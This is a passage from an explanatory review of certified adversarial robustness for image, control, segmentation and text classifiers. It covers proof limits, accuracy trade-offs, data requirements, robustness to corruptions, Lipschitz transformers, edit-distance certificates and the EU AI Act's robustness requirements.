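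Han and Kim then made the large network easier to verify. They replaced some of its unstable ReLUs with linear functions, choosing those that loosened the bounds in later layers the most. They also added a training penalty that pushed the remaining ReLUs to stay either active or inactive. The share of unstable ReLUs fell from 17.3% to 1.2%, and the verifier proved 51.4% of inputs robust. The gap between tested and proved robustness shrank from 74 points to 4, but clean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.9%, and accuracy under PGD from 74.1% to 55.8%.

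The same trade-off appears between certified training methods. When Melis and colleagues gave AD-CERT and CC-DIST the same teacher and the same settings at a perturbation size of 2/255, CC-DIST was 1.8 points more accurate on unchanged images and 1.6 points more accurate under attack, but its certified accuracy was 5.4 points lower.

A Lipschitz network's certified accuracy can be close to its accuracy under attack without a verifier, provided the bound on its Lipschitz constant is tight. The bound was too loose for the small 1-Lipschitz network of Chiu and colleagues, and the two accuracies came close only when they used their verifier.

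### Adversarial training has a price too

Adversarially trained networks also do worse on unchanged images than ordinary ones, so the lost accuracy should not all be attributed to certification. Papers on robustness rarely report the size of this drop. In July 2026, Bunzel calculated it for all 186 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard by looking up the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture as each.

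For 90 of the 186, a published figure existed for exactly the same architecture:

| Dataset and threat model | Networks with an exact match | Mean loss of clean accuracy | Mean loss against the best ordinary network, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |
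| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |

The column for exact matches comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but it may still understate the loss of accuracy. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks for the ℓ∞ limit used additional training data, while their ordinary counterparts generally did not. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the figures for ordinary networks from an older training recipe, although a newer one gives higher accuracy. On the other hand, the averages may overstate the loss for recent methods because they include many early ones. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

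One robust ImageNet network was 0.4 points more accurate than the ordinary network that matched it exactly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, lost the least accuracy relative to the best ordinary network, at 4.3 points.

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, making a network robust by any method has usually lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and making a small network's robustness provable has lowered it by another twenty.

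### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and constructed a classification problem in which it is. Here is a version with concrete numbers. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and consists of:

- one strong value, which equals the class in 95% of cases and its opposite in the other 5%;
- 10,000 weak values, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the class.

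Each weak value carries almost no information, but the average of the weak values has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can move the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong value is unaffected by this attack, but its accuracy is 95%.

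Every classifier faces this choice. After the attack, an ordinary input of class +1 looks exactly like an untouched input of class −1 whose strong value is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must correctly label at least four fifths of the inputs with a wrong strong value. It does this by relying on the weak values, and therefore mislabels at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look the same. Its accuracy under attack can't exceed 19%.

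To test whether photographs are like this, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest image of another class. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two images from different classes were 0.212 apart, or 54/255. A classifier that is robust at 8/255 needs them to be only a little more than 16/255 apart. In a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance was 24/255 after they removed three bad images, one of them a duplicate with more than one label.

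They also proved that this much separation is enough. Their proof uses a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. This extends the distance-based construction for two-class Lipschitz networks to any number of classes. If the classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier labels every image correctly, even after a change smaller than r.

These results do not contradict each other. The bell curves in Tsipras's problem overlap, so its classes are not separated and the theorem does not apply. Yang and colleagues have the better case for benchmark images. People label such images accurately and hardly notice changes of 8/255, which is further evidence that a good robust classifier exists.

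Their measurement is weaker support than it appears, though. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest of 3,072 differences, so one dissimilar value can put them far apart. More images could also reveal closer pairs. The classifier in the proof also has to know every image each class could contain, whereas a network has to infer the classes from examples, which current methods don't do well enough. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training and TRADES both did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout narrowed that difference for TRADES and improved its test accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

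### What particular proof methods cannot certify

A proof method may be unable to certify a robust classifier even when one exists. Theorems establish such limits for intervals, smoothing and Lipschitz networks.

**Intervals.** Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, some true claim about its task is beyond the reach of interval bounds. Take the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, with only the middle one a cat. The score

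M(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

equals 1 − |x|, is positive for "cat", and gives the right answer at every radius below 1. Around 0 with radius α, interval bound propagation finds that each ReLU can be as large as α, so its lower bound on the score is 1 − 2α. The proof fails from α = 0.5 onwards. One ReLU reaches α only at the right end of the interval and the other only at the left end, but the bound subtracts both.

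A score with a flat top and steep sides does better:

M(x) = 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9)

Interval bounds certify this network up to a radius of 0.95. Steeper sides bring the radius closer to 1, but interval bounds cannot certify any single network for every radius below 1. For these three points, if the radius is fixed in advance at any value below 1, there is still a network they can certify. Getting close to 1 requires steep slopes, which are harder to learn.

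**Smoothing in the ℓ∞ norm.** Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that the smoothing noise must grow with the number of pixels, whatever its distribution. To see why, pick a random sign for each of the d values in an image, multiply each value by its sign and add up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its sign shifts this sum by εd. The noise must spread the sum by roughly εd to hide that shift, or else a base classifier that depends only on the sum would change its vote. Averaged over all choices of signs, noise of standard deviation σ per value spreads the sum by only σ√d, so σ must be at least on the order of ε√d.

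For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ε√d is 1.74. If the winning class gets 90% of the votes under Gaussian noise, σ would have to be 1.36, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Even 100,000 unanimous votes would require a σ of 0.46. The same unanimous vote on ImageNet at 4/255 would require a σ of 1.6, which would obscure most of the image. The theorem covers certificates that use only the vote shares, so a method that uses more information about its base classifier might avoid this limit.

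The standard way to build a Lipschitz network in the ℓ∞ norm is to limit the absolute weights of each unit to a sum of 1 and apply an activation function to each number separately. Bohang Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that such networks cannot represent some very simple functions well. One example is detecting whether any of d inputs is 1 when each is either −1 or 1. The maximum of the inputs does this with a certified radius of 1.

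When all d inputs to a standard network are −1 and one switches to 1, a unit in the first layer changes by at most twice that input's weight. Since the unit's weights sum to at most 1, this change averages at most 2/d over the choice of input. The activation can't enlarge it, and later layers only form weighted sums with the same limit, so the final score also changes by at most 2/d on average. For at least one input, the score therefore has to change sign while moving by at most 2/d. The certified radius at one of the two points is then at most 1/d, which is about 0.0003 with 3,072 inputs.

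This argument does not apply to sorting, because the maximum responds fully to whichever input changes. The same researchers designed SortNet to use sorting for this reason. This may explain why it beats the ReLU networks at 8/255, though its 40.4% is still far below the accuracy that adversarial training reaches under attack.

### What more data buys

These limits don't apply to 1-Lipschitz networks with sorting, which can in theory represent good robust classifiers for well-separated classes. Yet they too perform poorly on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the main problem is a lack of training data.

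Robust learning can provably need far more data than ordinary learning, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. In the construction for 50,000 training examples, each input has 22 strong values, each −1 or 1, and one weak value of tiny size δ. An arbitrary rule assigns a class to each of the 2²² (about 4.2 million) patterns of strong values, and the weak value has the same sign as the class.

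A classifier can reach 100% clean accuracy by using the sign of the weak value. An attacker can set that value to zero with a change of size δ, so a robust classifier has to use the rule for the strong values. The training set covers at most 50,000 of that rule's 4.2 million entries. On the rest, a learner can do no better than chance on average, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. Each additional strong value doubles the number of examples the learner would need.

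They also prove an upper limit on the data required. If a classifier with ℓ∞ margin δ exists for inputs of d values between 0 and 1, then about 37 · (1/δ)ᵈ examples are enough to reach 99% robust accuracy at δ/2 by copying the label of the nearest example. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is roughly 10³⁷⁰⁰ images, far too many for the limit to be useful in practice.

Real classes don't follow an arbitrary rule, and we can infer little about photographs from the worst case alone. But Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same situation in CIFAR-10. They projected the images onto directions in which the images barely vary and could still train accurate classifiers on the projected images. An ordinary network can use these faint signals, but a small attack erases them, so a robust network has a harder problem to learn from the same images.

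Two further experiments count against other explanations. Networks built for robustness could fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, so they had enough capacity. The same kinds of network also did well on new images when they weren't trained for robustness. They failed only when they had to be robust on new images.

Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about five points each time the training set doubles. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images, or 800,000 instead of 50,000. Another 20 points would take nearly 13 million images in total.

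Nobody has that many labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, so researchers generate them. Brau and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Altstidl and others in which certified accuracy rose steadily with the number of generated images. Hu and colleagues tested generated data with LipNeXt on CIFAR-10:

| LipNeXt | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million weights | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
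| 256 million weights | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million weights | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Generated data helped most at the largest radius, where certified accuracy rose by 11.6 points. At 36/255 it rose by 6 points, about as much as one doubling of real data would add by Prach and Lampert's measure. Enlarging the network had lowered certified accuracy when it was trained without the generated images. Once they were included, doubling the number of weights raised every accuracy figure, but clean accuracy gained 4.5 points while certified accuracy at the two larger radii gained less than one.

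Scale has therefore improved the accuracy of Lipschitz networks more than it has increased the size of their certificates. On CIFAR-10, it has brought their clean accuracy close to that of adversarially trained networks, at least in the ℓ2 norm. The gap in robustness remains large, and adversarial training has also benefited from generated data.

On ImageNet too, the evidence suggests that more data helps more than a larger model. Training with generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by about three points, to slightly above that of a LipNeXt with more than ten times as many weights that was trained without them. Hu and colleagues did not report a LipNeXt trained on generated ImageNet images, and they leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work. Adversarial training has already been used at that scale, for the robust CLIP model trained on about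 a billion web images.

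## Whether a guarantee for small perturbations covers what goes wrong in use

A certificate covers only the changes inside its ε-ball, but weather and attackers can cause changes outside it. Fog or a slight turn of the camera can change an image by far more than ε without changing what it shows. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign instead of shifting every pixel by a few brightness steps.

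The table compares the usual limits with three ordinary changes to a CIFAR-10-sized image whose left half is black and right half is white.

| Change | Largest change to one value (ℓ∞) | Length of the change (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| White sticker of 5 × 5 pixels on the black half | 255/255 | 8.7 |
| Moving the picture one pixel to the left | 255/255 | 9.8 |
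| Halving the contrast | 64/255 | 13.9 |

Most people would not notice the one-pixel shift, yet it is about twenty times the ℓ2 limit. A network may well classify all three altered images correctly, but a certificate for the usual limits doesn't prove that it will. Researchers have proved robustness under some other threat models, including stickers, but each proof covers only its own set of changes. An object from none of the network's classes is a separate problem, and having the network abstain is a more natural remedy for it.

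### Fog, blur and other corruptions

Training for small attacks might still help with larger natural changes, since it teaches a network to ignore faint patterns. Researchers usually test this on CIFAR-10-C, which contains 75 altered copies of the CIFAR-10 test set, one for each of 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at each of five levels of severity. ImageNet-C and MNIST-C are similar test sets of altered photographs and handwritten digits.

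Results conflict on whether adversarial training helps with common image corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training lowered accuracy on MNIST-C and can greatly lower it on corrupted ImageNet photographs, especially those with fog or reduced contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) concludes that ℓp adversarial training is a strong baseline on CIFAR-10-C and on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C. One likely reason is the size of ε. The second study tuned ε to work best on the corruptions themselves, while networks trained to resist attacks use the ε set by the threat model.

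Certified networks have a similarly mixed record. *CTBENCH* (2024), the benchmark of certified training methods, compared certified, adversarially trained and ordinary networks on MNIST-C. Certified training helped on most corruptions, sometimes a lot. It did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges, but worse on images with a stripe across them. Both kinds of robust network failed when the brightness changed. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better on corrupted images, so certified accuracy is a poor guide to which network will cope with conditions such as bad weather.

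*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10-C, grouping the corruptions by spatial frequency. Certified radii shrank drastically on low-frequency corruptions, which change large areas of the image smoothly. Networks with only empirical robustness kept high accuracy on the same images, so the images were still recognisable. The training method in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) improved smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, but most of the existing methods it was compared with gained little.

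Many of these failures come from fog, low contrast and altered brightness, which change the pixel values across large regions of an image together. Such a change is very large in any ℓp norm, although a person can still easily recognize what the image shows. Noise makes small, unrelated changes across the image, which are much closer to what robust training prepares a network for.

### Networks that are too stable

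A small change to an image sometimes alters its true class, and a network certified to keep the original label is then guaranteed to misclassify the changed image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such images invariance-based adversarial examples. The change stays within ε and alters the label people give the image, but not the label the network gives it.

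Researchers have proved robustness on MNIST at ℓ∞ limits as large as 0.4, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. At 0.4, an attacker can turn black into dark grey (0.4) and white into light grey (0.6), which is enough to nearly erase one digit and faintly draw another.

To find such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit, searched the training set for the closest image of a different class after small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to look more like it, within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a limit of 0.4, the automatic changes succeeded on 37% of the digits and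 the hand-made ones on 88%.

The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that limit. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, as expected from its certificates. However, its labels matched people's on only 63% of those digits and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change of up to 0.4 could turn one digit into another.

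Undefended networks did better on these images than networks trained to be robust. Among the automatically generated examples at a limit of 0.3 that people labelled differently from the originals, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, while a network trained on PGD attacks at the same limit agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at increasing limits. Agreement with people fell as the limit rose, and even limits below 0.1 did some harm. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

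A network can do this and still score well on the ordinary test set because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits and hardly any that lie between two classes. A similar lack of in-between images weakens the argument that Yang and colleagues drew from the distances between CIFAR-10 images, because two classes can be well separated in a dataset even if there are possible images between them that people would assign to either class.

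A better measure of distance would solve the problem in principle. If a measure placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly, by picking the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself.

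The danger is smaller at the limits commonly used for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. But the usual limit isn't entirely safe, since Bartoldson and colleagues judged that more than a quarter of the images that fooled their best network at that limit were invalid. Larger certified radii are therefore better only up to a point, which differs from image to image.

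### Does certification make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may do harm. They object mainly to how researchers describe certificates, since papers often present the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Wrong predictions can also have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with the image.

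They add that an attacker can exploit the certificates. An attacker who sees a certified radius of 0.3 can save effort by not searching within it. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is sensible for a system whose weights are secret. Under the usual assumption that the attacker knows the network completely, the attacker can compute the radius anyway, and knowing it speeds up only attacks that use perturbations larger than the certificate covers.

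Cullen and colleagues' remaining objections concern practice. A radius of 2 means little to a hospital or a bank that doesn't know how far apart its own inputs typically are. A certificate in one norm leaves room for attacks measured in another, and few papers compare on equal terms how much computation smoothing, verifiers and Lipschitz networks need. Benchmarks such as MNIST and ImageNet may not resemble the data a company has. Above all, they fear "security theatre", in which a customer who hears "guarantee" may drop other precautions.

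The best reply is that the guarantee also covers the original image if the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius. Suppose a system receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5, and any attacker could have changed it by at most 0.4. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same label. The system can't tell whether an attack took place, but no attack of that size could have changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the limit. The network may still have been wrong about the original image, or the attacker may have exceeded the limit, and other parts of the system have to deal with both risks.

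They also consider the objection that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They agree, but think that misplaced confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. This is a prediction about how people behave, and they offer no measurements to support it. The risk of misplaced confidence is a good reason to state the norm, the radius and the possibility of a wrong answer alongside every certificate, but not a reason to prefer a network without one. A bound on sensitivity is useful as one component of a safe system, just as a bridge's load rating is useful even though it doesn't cover earthquakes.

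### Aircraft and control systems

Guarantees are most convincing where the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified are part of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers as input: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

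With inputs like these, engineers can write down what the network must do across a whole region. In one property that Reluplex checked, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed value whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower (in these networks, the lowest score wins). The proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in that region, not just a test set or small balls around known examples. It still assumes that the sensors measured the distance correctly and that the aircraft follows the advice. For some other properties, Reluplex returned situations in which a network broke the rule, and engineers could examine them.

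An ε-ball suits sensor errors, because a sensor's data sheet usually states how large they can be. In a control system, however, the network's output affects its next input, so a small error can grow from one step to the next. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues train control networks for this setting. They pass the entire set of possible inputs through the network, rather than a single attacked input, and penalise the network if the set of outputs is large. Verifiers could prove the resulting agents safe for input errors up to nine times as large as with standard reinforcement learning. Because standard training offers no protection against such errors, this figure doesn't show how much the method gains over training on attacks.

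### Certified image segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, for example "road" or "pedestrian". An attacker has one budget for the entire image and must share it among all the pixels. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use this to get better certificates from a Lipschitz network:

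1. Run the network once and compute each pixel's certified radius from its own margin. Pixels that are already wrong get a radius of zero.
2. Sort the pixels from the smallest radius to the largest.
3. Add up the squares of the radii in that order, and stop before the total exceeds ε². No attack within ε can make more pixels wrong than the number added.

Suppose five pixels have radii of 0, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. If each pixel is judged separately, only the last is safe. The squares of the first three radii add up to 0.0061, which is less than ε² = 0.01, but adding the fourth gives 0.0125. At most three pixels can therefore be wrong at once, so the certified pixel accuracy is 40% instead of 20%. The squares add because the Lipschitz constant limits the combined change to all the outputs, and changing one pixel's class uses up part of that limit.

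On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% at ε = 0.1 and needed about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing on an unconstrained network reached 83.1%, but took about 62 seconds. At ε = 0.17 smoothing was further ahead, with 84.8% against 77.3%. Of the two, only the faster certificate is practical for real-time uses such as driving, where a minute per frame is too slow.

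However, the radius is very small. A Cityscapes image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has over three million colour values. A change of length 0.1 spread evenly over all of them moves each value by about a seventieth of one brightness step. An attacker could instead put the whole change into one value and move it by 25 steps, but neither change resembles the effect of rain on a windscreen.

Massena and colleagues also certified a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel. For a doctor, the important error is a missed polyp, so they bounded the share of polyp pixels that the network could miss under attack. The bound was 61% at ε = 0.1 and 87% at ε = 0.3. The true worst case may be much better, because the calculation allows combinations of output changes that no input could produce. Still, even at ε = 0.1, the network is only guaranteed to find 39% of the polyp, which is of little use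 to a surgeon. The method quickly bounds the kind of error that matters, but the bounds aren't yet good enough for this task.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Massena and colleagues left out networks with attention because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Large language models also use attention, so the same problem applies to them. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. For each token, attention computes a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on products of their embeddings.

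Three tokens with one number each are enough to show the problem. Let the tokens be x, c and −c, and set all the learned weights to 1. The output for the first token is

( x·e^(x·x) + c·e^(x·c) − c·e^(−x·c) ) / ( e^(x·x) + e^(x·c) + e^(−x·c) )

At x = 0 the output is 0, and its slope with respect to x is (1 + 2c²)/3, which is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. No single L works for every input, because c can be arbitrarily large. If the inputs stay within a known range, a finite bound exists, but it can be far too large to be useful. Transformers usually keep their inputs in range with layer normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard spread. Brau and colleagues point out that this step has no finite constant either, because it enormously magnifies tokens whose numbers have almost no spread.

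Several designs replace the parts of a transformer that make it hard to certify. LipsFormer, as Brau and colleagues describe it, compares tokens by the angle between them instead of by their product, and centres the numbers without rescaling them. *LipShiFT* (2025) gives certificates for a modified vision transformer that replaces attention with shifting channels between neighbouring positions, much as LipNeXt does. This change makes the model certifiable, but the certificate does not cover attention.

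### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept attention and trained a language model of 145 million weights under a limit that held throughout training. They made several changes to the usual design:

- They removed layer normalisation and capped the size of each embedding.
- After every training step, they limited the norm of every weight matrix.
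- They divided the products in attention by the number of dimensions d instead of by √d. This makes attention 1-Lipschitz as long as its inputs have a size of at most 1.
- In a network with N layers, each residual layer computes a weighted average, (N − 1)/N of its input plus 1/N of the block's output, instead of adding the two. If the block is 1-Lipschitz, so is the average.

The table shows how often the models predicted the next token of internet text correctly.

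| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tight limit on the weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit, four times the training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model | none | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is finite but useless for a certificate, and it is probably extremely loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one, so its values stayed far smaller than the bound allowed. Once the inputs to attention may exceed a size of 1, the bound grows multiplicatively with every layer and soon becomes enormous.

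Even the bound of 10 doesn't certify the model's answer against replacing one token with another. Newhouse and colleagues measure size by the root mean square of a token's numbers, which is at most 1 for an embedding. A replacement can therefore change the embedding by up to 2, and the bound then allows the scores to change by up to 20. The scores are at most about 8 in size, so the bound doesn't rule out any answer.

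Newhouse and colleagues did better on a small scale, training a transformer with a bound below 2 that correctly predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's plays. They tested resistance to attacks only on small image networks without attention. There, a network with a bound of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly as attacks grew stronger than one with a bound of 7,619. Their transformers also trained stably without the usual safeguards, which may be the main benefit.

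Work on existing language models has made less progress. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a formally checked theorem about how errors add up across a transformer's blocks, but the theorem needs a Lipschitz constant for each block, which the paper assumes for real transformers. It certifies bounds only for some sublayers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and only near particular inputs.

### Certificates counted in character edits

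Text raises a second problem, because it has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that ℓp norms don't apply directly to text and that researchers use the Levenshtein distance instead. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, so "cat" and "cart" are one edit apart.

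*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents text classifiers that are 1-Lipschitz in Levenshtein distance. An edit inserts, removes or replaces one character's embedding, so its effect on the first layer is at most the length of the longest embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger. Each later layer has its own Lipschitz constant, and these multiply as they do for images. If one edit can change the margin M by at most G, the prediction is certified for M/G edits, rounded down. For example, with G = 1 and a margin of 2.4, it is certified for two edits.

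The table gives results for one network on each of four tasks. AG-News sorts news stories by topic, and SST-2 and IMDB sort film reviews into positive and negative. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles.

| Dataset | Clean | One edit: under attack | One edit: certified | Two edits: under attack | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
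| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

For a single edit, the researchers could try every possibility, up to 85,686 versions of one text. The true robust accuracy on AG-News was 62.1%, and the certified accuracy was less than two thirds of that. The exhaustive check took 29 seconds per text, while the certificate took about a hundredth of a second. Checking every combination of two edits took too long. Long texts were easier to certify than short ones, presumably because one character matters less in them.

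In a separate comparison on SST-2, the 1-Lipschitz constraint reduced the small network's clean accuracy from between 86% and 89% with ordinary training to below 67%. These classifiers have only one convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why the method doesn't extend to transformers: no one has a Lipschitz constant for the tokenizer, which groups characters before the model sees them; transformers that read single characters perform poorly; and attention has no finite Lipschitz constant to multiply.

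Smoothing avoids all three obstacles because it uses only the model's outputs. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives edit-distance certificates from a vote of the model's predictions on copies of the text with parts deleted at random. As with images, each certificate requires many runs of the model and holds only with high probability.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe" are one edit apart, and a classifier certified to treat them alike would make the same mistake as the over-stable digit classifier. A paraphrase may need a hundred edits and still mean the same thing. All these certificates also concern a single label for a whole text, whereas a chatbot writes long answers. Someone trying to manipulate a chatbot can add whole paragraphs, so a guarantee for two character edits covers very little of what could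 go wrong.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

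Article 15 doesn't require a mathematical proof, and it sets no norm, radius or minimum robust accuracy. Either adversarial training with a thorough attack evaluation or a certified network could satisfy it. It also covers much more than ε-balls, since systems must be as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies in their surroundings. Backups and fail-safe plans are listed as possible ways to achieve this. Under the article, the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so what counts as "appropriate" in practice will depend heavily on technical standards.

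An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Anyone who follows it has to use such methods, but the standard is voluntary, and an earlier part of the same series also describes statistical and empirical testing. Neither the AI Act nor the standard requires a company to prove that its network is robust.

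Cullen and colleagues also discuss more general frameworks, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, under which organisations are expected to monitor and reassess their risks continuously. A certificate can serve as evidence of this. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a small organisation may satisfy an auditor just by recording the certificates, while a larger one would have to work out what its staff and other software should do when an input has no certificate.
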